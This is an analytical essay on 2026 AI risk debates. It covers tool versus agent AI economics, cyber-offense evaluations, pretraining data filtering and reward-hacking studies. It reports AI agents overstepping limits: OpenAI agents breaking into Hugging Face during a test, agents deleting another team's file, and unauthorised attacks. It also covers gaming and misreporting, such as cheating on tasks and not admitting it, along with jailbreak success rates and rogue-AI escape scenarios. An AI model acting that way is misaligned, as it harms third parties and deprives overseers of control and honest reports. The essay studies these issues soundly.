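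In a keynote that July, published as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan said that their framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself. He reported that over about two years the accuracy of leading AI agents had risen dramatically, but their reliability by only five or ten percentage points. He thinks that, for now, an agent can be general, automated or used where the stakes are high, but not all three at once. He also doubted that AI was close to the great leaps of human creativity. AI systems have since solved famous problems in mathematics. This weakens his doubt, although he did expect AI to do best at work that is easy to check. An August essay listed in Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* reports early evidence, from two case studies, that agents can't yet do open-ended AI research.

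### Power that nobody granted

Narayanan and Kapoor's view implies that a model will have to work reliably where little is at stake before anyone lets it act quickly and unaided on something important. They imagine a robot that ignores traffic laws when told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before giving it a more important job.

OpenAI's agents broke out during an early trial of this kind. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford University, writes in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* that OpenAI had disabled safeguards and told the system to pursue advanced attacks. The system inferred that Hugging Face's files might help it cheat on the test, and exploited flaws in both companies' security. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) adds that no human knew of or approved the intrusion.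 Although OpenAI chose to run the test, nobody chose to give the agents access to Hugging Face, so Kapoor's claim that power depends on human choices needs an exception for systems that can break in.

The aftermath fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view better. Hugging Face detected and contained the intruder, and the agents never moved themselves off OpenAI's computers. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, argues in AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test* that basic engineering would have prevented the incident. If so, Narayanan and Kapoor are right that people could have controlled these agents, but they are too optimistic about whether a company in a hurry would do that engineering.

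Kaplan finds the incident reassuring because the system finished its task and reported the results, which he considers evidence that AI has no goals of its own. The security expert Alan Woodward likewise told Scientific American that it wasn't "really running amok". Even if they are right, an instruction to do well on a test was enough to cause a break-in at Hugging Face, just as an instruction to make bottles ruined Wiener's factory owner.

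Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* asks whether a smarter system given the same task would have manipulated Hugging Face's staff, covered its tracks or resisted a shutdown. The post cites the policy analyst Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that only misbehaves, as these agents did, and a rogue AI that has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. If a rogue AI kept running while people with equally capable AI made determined efforts to stop it, that would show Narayanan and Kapoor were wrong, but by then it would be very late to start the security work they recommend.

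## How much benefit would be lost without superhuman or autonomous AI

Narayanan and Kapoor's limits on what AI may do alone and Aguirre's ban on the most capable general systems would both reduce AI's benefits. How much depends on whether those benefits come from AI acting alone, outperforming the best experts, or simply being cheap and available.

### The delay of a human check

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives two reasons to expect agents to beat tools. One is that a person who has to approve each step slows the whole process. Branwen's example is a program that trades shares in fractions of a second. If a human overseer accounts for half the time each decision takes, no improvement to the program can make trading more than twice as fast.

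Suppose a bank takes ten days to decide on a loan. Software analyses the application for five days, and a person reviews the result for another five. Software that is ten times faster cuts the total to five and a half days. Even instant software would only cut it to five days, doubling the speed. If the review took only one of the ten days, faster software could make the decision at most ten times faster.

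If review takes a share *h* of the original time and everything else becomes *s* times faster, the whole process becomes 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*) times faster. This speedup can't exceed 1/*h*, however large *s* gets.

| Review's share of the original time | Speed-up if the rest becomes 10 times faster | Speed-up if the rest becomes instant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
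| 1% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

As the AI improves, companies lose more by keeping a human reviewer. Branwen expects them to remove the reviewer, even if the AI that takes over is worse in some other respects.

But this limit applies only to the speed of each decision. A bank with ten reviewers can approve ten times as many loans as a bank with one, although each customer still waits five days. Human review therefore mostly adds expense in lending, but it may make share trading unviable, because a late trading decision is worthless. A company can also review less often. The bill-paying agent in the previous section works at full speed because a person set its daily limit in advance.

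In other cases, another step takes much longer than the human review. If a drug trial takes five years and a doctor spends a month checking the AI's plan for it, skipping the check would save less than 2 percent of the total time.

Branwen adds that reviewers can introduce mistakes. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of computers. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves, but later players mostly picked from the computer's suggestions. By about 2007, human errors increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. This is convincing for chess, where the program is designed to win, as the player wants. Checking whether an AI is pursuing the wrong goal is a different job. In Hogan's novel, someone who couldn't improve on TITAN's engineering could still have noticed that the rocks would land on people.

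Human checks make an automated tool slower and less profitable, but the delay sometimes makes it safe by giving people a chance to intervene. Branwen cites the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost more than $400 million in under an hour in 2012 when its automated system malfunctioned. He argues that no firm of this kind could use many human checks and stay profitable, so people struggle to find the fault before the losses mount.

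### Are agents better at thinking?

Branwen also argues that an agent will be better at working things out, even when its owner only wants an answer, because it can choose what to look at, how long to think and which data to collect.

For example, a chemist might have 1,000 doses of a substance in order of strength and want to find the weakest toxic one. A program that learns from randomly chosen tests may need hundreds of results, while one that chooses its own tests can find the answer in about ten by testing the middle dose, discarding half the range and repeating. In a real case, AlphaGo reached professional level by learning to predict the moves in human games, then became superhuman by playing against itself.

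Branwen also offers a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always behave like a tool by only answering questions. Like the earlier comparison of safe and unsafe agents, this proof doesn't show how large the difference is. Branwen accepts that agents can be harder to build and need more computation to train.

Many of his examples are also choices that a system makes internally, such as which part of a picture to examine. AlphaGo chose its moves in a simulated game and controlled nothing else. Developers could allow such choices and still require a person's approval before a system sends an email or spends money. The argument therefore does little to weaken the case for the tools that Drexler and Aguirre want. It is a bigger problem for Bengio's Scientist AI, because Bengio rules out training that depends on what happens after the system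 answers.

Autonomy in the outside world matters more when the data don't exist until someone acts. Branwen points out that a robot arm moving at random would almost never grip anything, so a program that studied only those movements would have almost no successes to learn from. Much of experimental science also depends on data that someone must act to produce. A scientist can carry out the experiments that a tool recommends, but that brings back the delay of waiting for a human.

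### Tool World and Agent World

In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (2025), a report for the American research organisation RAND, Tobias Sytsma tried to estimate how much a whole economy would lose if AI were limited to tools. The report compares two imaginary economies between 2025 and 2045. In Tool World, AI only assists people. In Agent World, AI can do any job at least as well as a person, and companies can run as many AI workers as they have computers for.

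AI affects growth in two ways in this model. One is production. In Tool World, output is

*Y* = *K*<sup>0.35</sup>(*AL*)<sup>0.65</sup>

where *K* is the stock of machines and buildings, *A* is the level of technology and *L* is the number of human workers. In Agent World, Sytsma replaces *L* with *L* + *ωN*. Here *N* is the number of AI agents and *ω* is the number of human workers each one is worth, which ranges from 1 to 10. Agents that doubled the effective workforce would raise output by 57 percent even before anyone built more machines.

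The other is research, which improves *A*. New ideas get harder to find as knowledge grows, so an economy needs ever more researchers to keep the same pace. Tools make each human researcher 10 to 90 percent more productive. In Agent World, AI researchers join the human ones, and each counts as 1 to 20 people. Their number depends on how much society spends on computing, which ranges from 0.3 to 10 percent of output, and on how many agents each unit of computing can run. The price of computing falls by 15 percent a year until it reaches 1 percent of its 2025 level. Sometime between 2026 and 2030, agents also become able to help increase their own numbers.

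Nobody knows the right values for most of these quantities, so Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different combinations. Agent World grew by 5.8 percent a year on average and Tool World by 2.0 percent. The mean difference was 3.8 percentage points and the median was 2.6. By 2045, Agent World's economy was on average about 3.6 times as large as Tool World's. Tool World came out slightly ahead in about 2 percent of the runs, in which agents were inefficient and computing was scarce.

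The 3.8 is an average of growth rates, and the 3.6 is an average of final sizes, which compounding pulls upwards. An economy that grew 3.8 points faster in every run would end up only about 2.1 times as large after twenty years (1.038<sup>20</sup> ≈ 2.1). Suppose instead that there were only two runs, and Agent World had no advantage in the first and grew 7.6 points faster in the second. Its average advantage would still be 3.8 points, but it would finish level in the first run and 4.3 times as large in the second, for an average of about 2.7.

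Sytsma's most extreme runs have a much greater effect. In some of them Agent World finishes several orders of magnitude larger, and a single run in which it was 1,000 times larger would raise the average ratio across 1,000 runs by about 1. The median advantage of 2.6 points is a better guide to a typical run. At that advantage, Agent World ends up about 1.7 times as large, which is still a very large difference but less than half of the headline figure.

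### What the comparison assumes

In Sytsma's Agent World, safety is already solved. Its agents work reliably for people, nobody uses them to cause a disaster, and workers who lose their jobs move smoothly into other work or leisure. Sytsma therefore presents the result as an upper bound on the economic benefit and doesn't recommend either world.

The assumptions behind the comparison also put tools at a disadvantage. Tool World's growth depends on the human population, which grows by only 0.5 to 0.7 percent a year, while agents free Agent World from that limit. Sytsma therefore calls Agent World's faster growth "unsurprising". Tools also help each researcher by the same amount throughout a run, so a tool in 2045 is no more helpful than one in 2025, however cheap computing has become. Tools help factories and offices only through the ideas that researchers produce. Drexler's AI services would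 not fit in this Tool World.

The model is more informative about autonomy than about superhuman ability. At the bottom of Sytsma's range, an agent is only as productive as a person. The best predictor of the gap between the two worlds is how many agents a given amount of computing can run, although the agents' research skill and society's investment in computing also matter a lot. Much of the gain comes from adding a vast number of workers, who don't need to be exceptionally capable.

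The extra growth also comes mostly from replacing almost all human researchers. Growth improved only slightly when agents made up less than a quarter of researchers, but when they made up more than 90 percent, Agent World's annual growth rate was at least 25 percentage points higher by 2045. If Sytsma is right, a cautious policy that allows a few supervised agents into each laboratory would give up most of the possible growth. However, Sytsma had to guess how a research workforce made up mainly of AI would behave, and small changes in that guess have large effects on projected growth.

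### Why growth might be much slower

Sytsma assumes that agents can take over any work from people. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) assume that production is limited by its weakest links. For example, a bakery with unlimited dough can't sell more bread than its ovens can bake. Across an economy, such limits resemble the bank's problem with its loan reviewer.

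In a draft they mark as very preliminary, Jones and Tonetti find that automation makes growth accelerate, but slowly. Output is only 4 percent higher after twenty years than it would have been with steady growth, and 19 percent higher after forty. The blog Conversable Economist (2026) describes another of Jones's illustrative calculations, in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, or half of everything that goes into the economy. Even then, output rises by less than a fifth.

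Jones and Tonetti also compare a future in which machines eventually do everything with one in which people keep a small set of tasks forever. In the very long run, income per person differs immensely between the two, because the remaining human tasks limit growth. But for the next 75 years it is much the same in both, so reserving certain decisions for people might cost little within a lifetime. This doesn't show that requiring a person to approve every action an AI takes would also cost little, because such a rule would reserve far more than a small set of tasks.

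Bayesian Investor (2026), another blog, objects that automation will arrive sooner than Jones expects, and predicts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in the fastest scenario that Jones and Tonetti consider. AI has improved quickly since they wrote their draft, but faster progress on tasks that AI already does well doesn't remove the weak links. The economy can't grow at anything like 30 percent until AI takes over the slow tasks too.

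Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links may also delay the benefits of AI while bringing the dangers forward. Large economic gains require machines to take over the vast majority of the weak links, but an attacker needs to break only one. An AI that is superhuman only at software might do little for growth and still help someone hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. If so, the danger threshold for that harm could be far below the usefulness threshold for rapid growth.

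### How much risk the benefits would justify

In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (working paper 2023, journal version 2024), Jones asked how large a risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. He imagined an AI that raises consumption by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in each year of use. He made up the risk to show how the trade-off works.

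The rule is to keep using the AI as long as another year of growth is worth more than the lives it puts at risk. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times the average person's annual consumption. A 1 percent chance of losing that year is therefore equivalent to losing 6 percent of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10 percent that people gain. As people get richer, though, they value their lives more and extra consumption less. They should stop once a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, because the 1 percent risk then cancels out the benefit of growth.

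How soon they reach that point depends on how quickly extra money loses its value, which economists measure with a number called risk aversion. If the number is 1, every doubling of consumption improves people's lives by the same amount, and they should use the AI for forty years. They would become 55 times richer but run a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the number is 2, each doubling is worth half as much as the one before, and they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have run a 4 percent risk of extinction.

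The answer depends just as much on how dangerous the AI is. If it has a 2 percent chance each year of killing everyone, the risk costs 12 percent of a year's consumption from the start, and people should never switch it on, whichever value is right.

In a second version of the model, people face the danger only once, when they adopt the AI. Without it, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The table gives the largest chance of extinction that would be worth accepting:

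| Risk aversion | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

At a risk aversion of 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies little more risk than rapid growth does, because people soon get nearly all the benefit that money can provide. Longer lives increase the justified risk much more, because another healthy decade is worth a great deal even to someone who has little use for a fifth car.

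The last column assumes that only the dangerous AI can reduce the death rate. Aguirre, who would wait for AGI and use tools in the meantime, would dispute that. Under Jones's formula, the case for taking a large risk depends mostly on cures that tools could never find. With a risk aversion of 2, the acceptable risk is 29 percent if safe tools can't reduce the death rate at all. It falls to about 18 percent if they could reduce the rate from 1 to 0.75 percent, half as far as the dangerous AI could, and to about 4 percent if they could achieve the whole reduction.

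Jones's calculation also favours taking the risk by treating a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. He notes that many people would disagree. The calculation leaves out the possibility of waiting while researchers make the AI safer, as well.

Sytsma estimates that Tool World's safety would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 years of current output to make up for its slower growth. The more risk-averse people are, the lower this value is. In slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones estimates that avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to an American, slightly more than a year's output per person. Based on these two estimates, Tool World would have to lower the chance of everyone dying by between 1 and 2.5 percentage points to be the better choice. If Agent World's advantage continued after 2045, Sytsma's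 range would rise to between 2.4 and 7.7 years of output, and the reduction in risk would have to be about 2 to 7 points.

Yudkowsky would say that Tool World passes this test easily. Someone who puts the whole danger at half a percent would choose Agent World.

### Benefits that need neither

The economic models describe an AI workforce that doesn't exist yet. The benefits people have already had from AI give some evidence of which abilities matter.

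Many of AI's benefits have required neither superhuman ability nor autonomy. Sytsma cites estimates that existing AI tools raise productivity by 14 to 60 percent across a range of occupations and tasks. A program that drafts a letter for a lawyer to correct can save time even if it writes no better than the lawyer. A ban on superhuman systems would preserve these benefits, as long as companies could still improve the weaker models behind them.

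### Superhuman skill without autonomy

Narrow systems have been superhuman at some scientific tasks for years. In the 2020 round of an international contest to predict the shapes of proteins, AlphaFold's typical error in placing a protein's backbone was just under one ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method had a typical error of 2.8 ångströms. John Jumper and colleagues reported the result in *Nature* in 2021, and DeepMind has since published predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins.

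Weather forecasting is similar. In 2024, also in *Nature*, Ilan Price and colleagues compared DeepMind's GenCast with the leading European system, which simulates the physics of the atmosphere. GenCast was more accurate on 97 percent of 1,320 measures and produced a fifteen-day forecast in eight minutes. Neither AlphaFold nor GenCast acts on its results, since a chemist decides which protein to study and a forecaster decides whether to issue a storm warning.

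The mathematical results of 2026 are a harder test for supporters of narrow AI, because general models produced them. In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, 2026). The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each (Zvi Mowshowitz, *New Math from OpenAI*, 2026). In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts 32 of the hundred most-discussed open problems as solved in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025.

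These results needed superhuman ability, since the best mathematicians had tried many of the problems and failed. They needed much less autonomy, because a model that receives a problem and returns a proof doesn't have to send messages, spend money or control a machine. Human review needn't cause much delay, because a computer can check a proof once someone has written it in a suitable language. Progress on 372 of 4,000 problems is a success rate of only about 9 percent, but failures do little harm when they are easy to recognise.

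These results show that proofs can be extremely valuable to mathematics, though they don't settle Yudkowsky's doubt that proofs could save the world. Even so, people disagree about how much mathematics has gained. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), 25 Fields Medal winners objected that solving problems is only a proxy for the understanding mathematicians want. The skill can also do harm outside mathematics, since AI has found weaknesses in cryptography.

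General models reached these results first, but it isn't clear that they had to be general. A system trained only on mathematics might have done as well with the same computing power, and Goldfeder and colleagues would expect it to do better.

### General and specialised models in biology

Protein design is one field where general and specialised models now compete directly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) reports that the company's models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the work, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five targets in the main experiment. Specialised models then supplied the sequences of amino acids that make up the proteins and chose which candidates to test. Of the 322 designs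 tested in the laboratory, 35 (10.9 percent) attached to their targets.

For comparison, the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, reported a success rate of 19 percent. The two experiments had different designs and targets, so this doesn't prove that RFdiffusion is better. OpenAI's results also varied greatly between targets. *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), from the Japanese site oaoage, reports that 18 of the 35 successes involved a single target, and another target had only one.

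General models may soon overtake specialised programs at protein design. In a computer test of designing a protein around a fixed piece, OpenAI's strongest internal model succeeded 43.7 percent of the time, compared with 27.8 percent for the specialised program RFdiffusion, although GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. General models remain weak at AlphaFold's task of predicting a whole protein's shape from its sequence, as oaoage notes. A laboratory without general AI would have lost little in protein design by November 2026, because it could have used the specialised programs. The loss would grow if the internal model's advantage held up in laboratory tests.

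### Where autonomy helps

In August, Anthropic gave Claude a protein-design project and let it decide which specialised programs to install and run. *Claude designed proteins that worked in a real lab* (Jeroen Vonk, 2026) reports that 354 of the 1,320 designs (27 percent) attached to their targets. Claude had at least one success against 14 of the 15 targets the laboratories could measure.

In *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, Joe Horsman (2026) argues that Claude hadn't learned anything new about proteins. It used programs that protein designers already use every day, and Anthropic's instructions explained at length how to choose between them and filter the results. Claude contributed by running the project, so that someone without a specialist's training could have one done. This is a benefit of autonomy without superhuman knowledge. It is less impressive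 than it first appears, because a trained person could have done the same work more slowly.

A person could also have approved each stage without adding much to the total time. Two outside companies had to make and test the proteins, a step that a faster AI could not have shortened. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) says AI's major gains came more slowly in biology than in mathematics because of this dependence on laboratories.

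For now, keeping a person in charge loses less of AI's benefit in medicine than in share trading or in writing software, where an agent can test a change in seconds. That could change if AI also ran the laboratories, because a month of human review would then be a larger share of a shorter process. But cells would still take days to grow, and doctors would still have to wait years to learn whether a drug helped patients live longer.

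## Whether usefulness and danger rise together in real systems

A chemist can design proteins with programs that have no skill at hacking or deception. If every use of AI were like this, governments could ban dangerous systems and people would lose little. How much people would lose in practice depends on whether the same skills can be used for both good and harm, whether a system can do harm while it is still worse than people at many things, and whether developers can remove the harmful abilities and keep the rest.

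### Breaking into networks

Companies pay security experts to break into their networks so they can fix weaknesses before criminals find them. Criminals need the same skill, and AI now has a great deal of it. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how the institute, a research organisation within the British government, tested three OpenAI models on the hardest simulated company network it has built. Both Astra models took over the network without human help in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, never took it over.

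The institute hadn't planted a way into the network for the models to find, and its technical paper, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), says the network's design had passed a security review. In April, by contrast, the best model only sometimes finished a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network called The Last Ones. The table combines the AI Security Institute's results from April with the run counts in EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

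| Model | Simulated network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | Never finished; completed 16 of 32 steps on average |
| Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | Finished 3 of 10 runs; completed 22 of 32 steps on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | Never finished |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | Finished 11 runs; a technical fault stopped the twelfth |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | Finished 12 of 12 runs |

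GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

The test was easier than a real attack. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. Nobody was defending the network, whereas Hugging Face's staff noticed and contained OpenAI's agents in July. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than intended. The result therefore doesn't show that a member of the public could use GPT-6.2 Astra to break into a well-guarded company. The comparison between models is more reliable, because GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantages and still failed every time.

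A jump from no successes to all successes on a long attack can come from a smaller improvement at each step. If an attack takes 32 steps and a single mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time will finish about 3 percent of its attempts, while one that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will finish about 72 percent. Real models can retry a step, so these figures are only illustrative. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a less abrupt change on the security company's separate challenges, which use real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of the easy challenges and 39 percent of the hard ones, compared with 14 and 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category.

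The same arithmetic applies to legitimate work. Nobody can leave a model to rewrite a large program if it gets one step in ten wrong. A developer who makes agents reliable enough for long jobs therefore also makes them reliable enough for long attacks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute similarly thinks hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy.

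This complicates DeepMind's plan, which relies on precautions starting to fail while models are still too weak to cause a catastrophe. A harm that takes many steps could go from nearly impossible to likely between one model and the next, even though the underlying skill has improved gradually.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

In cryptography, the useful skill and the dangerous one are even harder to tell apart, because researchers learn to trust a code by trying to break it and failing. In July, Anthropic announced that researchers using Claude Mythos Preview had greatly weakened HAWK, a proposed way of signing digital messages, and found a new attack on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither result affected any system in use.

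HAWK is a "post-quantum" design, meant to withstand future quantum computers, which could break many of today's codes. Engineers are now choosing and installing such designs. For that reason, the cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes. In the best case, the designs that survive will deserve much more confidence.

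In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that already protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and restricted access to the findings. They say that the official post-quantum standards are unaffected and that the public faces no immediate threat.

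Timing makes the difference between these two cases. Researchers found HAWK's weakness before anyone depended on it, so the discovery was almost entirely beneficial. A weakness in a code that people already use can help attackers until the last user has replaced it. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward the replacement of their own codes by several years, to the first half of 2027.

The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries "a significant threat" in a notice it issued alone. In a joint notice the same day, the NSA and two other agencies found no immediate and widespread threat. Both can be true if the weaknesses are serious but very few people know what they are. Outsiders can't judge, because neither company has named the codes concerned.

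The companies also point out that the weaknesses already existed before the models found them. But the models may have made them much easier to find. Two companies made such discoveries within months of each other, which suggests that a third company with a similar model could do the same, and it might not tell anyone.

Usefulness and danger rise together in breaking into networks and breaking codes, because the same ability can help or harm depending on the user's purpose. That isn't true of everything AI does. GenCast, for example, became better at forecasting the weather without becoming better at breaking into networks.

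### Danger below human level

An AI's weakness at some task is reassuring only if the harm in question requires that task. A criminal who sends out a million fraudulent emails doesn't need a model that could run a company or write a good novel. AI can therefore be dangerous before it reaches "human level", the point at which people often assume the danger begins.

An AI may not need the skills people use for the same job. The first computers to beat chess grandmasters almost certainly had a poorer feel for a position than their opponents, and made up for it by calculating further ahead. Go programs had been stronger than any person for years when the *Financial Times* reported in 2023 that an American amateur, Kellin Pelrine, had beaten one of the best in 14 games out of 15. He exploited a blind spot that a human expert probably wouldn't have had. Someone who knew about the blind spot beforehand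 might have wrongly concluded that the program couldn't yet beat champions.

In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than a hundred other companies warned that hospitals, water plants and other organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, because AI was making sophisticated hacking cheaper and easier to obtain, Axios reported. The companies expected models to keep improving at both attack and defence, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). That was a prediction, and some signatories sell security products, but simple arithmetic supports the claim that AI makes hacking cheaper.

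Lower cost can matter as much as greater skill, and it makes ordinary AI worthwhile to criminals as well as employers. Suppose one attempted attack in a thousand succeeds and earns the criminal $10,000, or $10 per attempt on average. A criminal who spends $50 worth of time on each attempt will lose money and presumably stop. If a cheap model can make each attempt for $2, the attacks become profitable even though they are no cleverer.

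How capable a model must be to do serious harm through such attacks also depends heavily on the victim. A model that poses no danger to a bank with up-to-date software may still be able to ruin a dentist who doesn't install updates.

The models available to criminals will also improve. The AI Security Institute found that downloadable models were six to ten months behind the best models on hacking tasks in 2025 and had since narrowed the gap. Its comparison covers progress up to February 2026, so it doesn't show how soon a downloadable model will match the Astra models.

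AI could therefore be dangerous while well below human level in many respects, at least when the harm comes from a large number of low-effort attempts. This does not show that a weak system could overpower a government, because governments resist, and a million clumsy attempts might only put them on guard.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

If a model learns how to do harm from its training data, developers could remove the relevant documents before training. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tried this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). The team trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model learns. They trained one on the full collection of text. For others, a program first picked out documents containing terms associated with biological weapons, and a small language model then selected which of those to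 discard. The filtering added less than 1 percent to the computation required.

The filtered models did little better than guessing on questions about knowledge that could help someone make such a weapon. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. They then tried to put the knowledge back, as someone who downloads a model might, by training the models on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models protected only after training.

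But a filtered model could still use dangerous information that it is given. A model that never learned how to make a poison can read the instructions if a search tool finds them. Filtering therefore protects best when the model can't access the web and the user doesn't already have the documents. This is a serious limitation because many products now include web search.

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, reports a more modest result from a similar method. Removing text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data lowered accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing would have scored 25 percent, so filtering removed about a third of the model's accuracy above chance. It caused no significant loss on harmless tasks.

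A model with 6.9 billion parameters is also very small by the standards of late 2026. A much more capable one might work out some of the missing facts from the ordinary biology in its training data. The phrase "unrelated subjects" also leaves out the people who most need the removed knowledge. A vaccine researcher may need to know exactly what makes a virus spread, so the filtered model would be less useful to them as well as less dangerous.

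Filtering suits dangers that depend on particular facts. It seems much less promising for hacking, if the institute is right that hacking ability comes from general programming skill. A developer could delete every document about computer crime and still have a model that can analyze programs and find their flaws. The developer might be unable to remove that ability without making the model a poor programmer.

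The alternative is to leave the knowledge in and train the model to refuse harmful requests. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the security company's tests, includes attempts to talk models out of refusing. A single attempt to get help with biological weapons had a 2.9 percent chance of succeeding against GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2 percent against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, someone would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 24 attempts against GPT-6.2 Astra. A company can block a user who keeps trying, but it can't block someone who runs a downloaded model at home.

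Developers can therefore remove part of the threat while keeping most of the usefulness, and this is easier in biology than in computing. In both fields, the protection doesn't work well against a patient person with the right documents.

### Does capability explain cheating?

All the dangers so far involve a person who wants to do harm, but a model can also misbehave when its user asks for something innocent. Gray Swan measures one form of this, which researchers call reward hacking, where an agent fools the scoring system, defeats the purpose of the task or crosses a boundary to finish. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives the example of an agent that had to free up space on a shared system. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

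Gray Swan tested 20 models in 25 scenarios, running each variant five times. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, at 0.8 percent of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8 percent. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives rates of 4.1 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 and 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7. Several downloadable models also had some of the highest rates.

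The model that took over Zero Energy in all 12 runs cheated least, which is evidence that cheating doesn't simply increase with capability. It is more plausible that weaker models cheat more, because they more often face tasks they can't do honestly. But the seven lowest cheating rates all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic models, which suggests that a developer's training matters too. The tracker can't separate the two explanations, because the companies with some of the most capable models may also have worked hardest to stop them cheating. A better test would compare models of different ability that one company had trained in the same way.

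Other experiments kept the models the same and changed the circumstances. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested more than 20,000 agents running on six leading models. A third of them cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated. In networks of 256 agents, the rate was 44 percent for agents with a cheating neighbour and 2 percent for the rest. Because the agents ran on the same models, capability can't explain differences this large.

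Instructions also affect how often models cheat. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on hacking exercises. Strict warnings reduced cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, although four of the models cheated more after a warning.

A low rate on Gray Swan's tasks doesn't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. In July the AI Security Institute tested five leading models for cheating on hacking tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and that most wouldn't admit it. In September the institute found that GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of Gray Swan's best performer, carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. In one of the institute's tests, agents acted against real people and organisations on the live internet.

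The risk also depends on how much damage a model does when it cheats. Suppose a weak agent cheats in 60 percent of its jobs and does $1 of damage each time, while a strong one cheats in 0.8 percent but does $1,000 of damage each time because it has more access and its owners trust it more. The weak agent does an average of 60 cents of damage per job, and the strong one does $8. A more capable model could therefore be more dangerous even if it cheated much less often.

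This is why the Zero Energy result and the two Gray Swan figures can't be substituted for one another. The British institute measured what GPT-6.2 Astra can do without restrictions. Gray Swan's weapons test measured how easily a stranger can get past the model's refusals, and its cheating test measured what the model does when nobody has asked for harm. A model could do well on any one of these tests and badly on the others.

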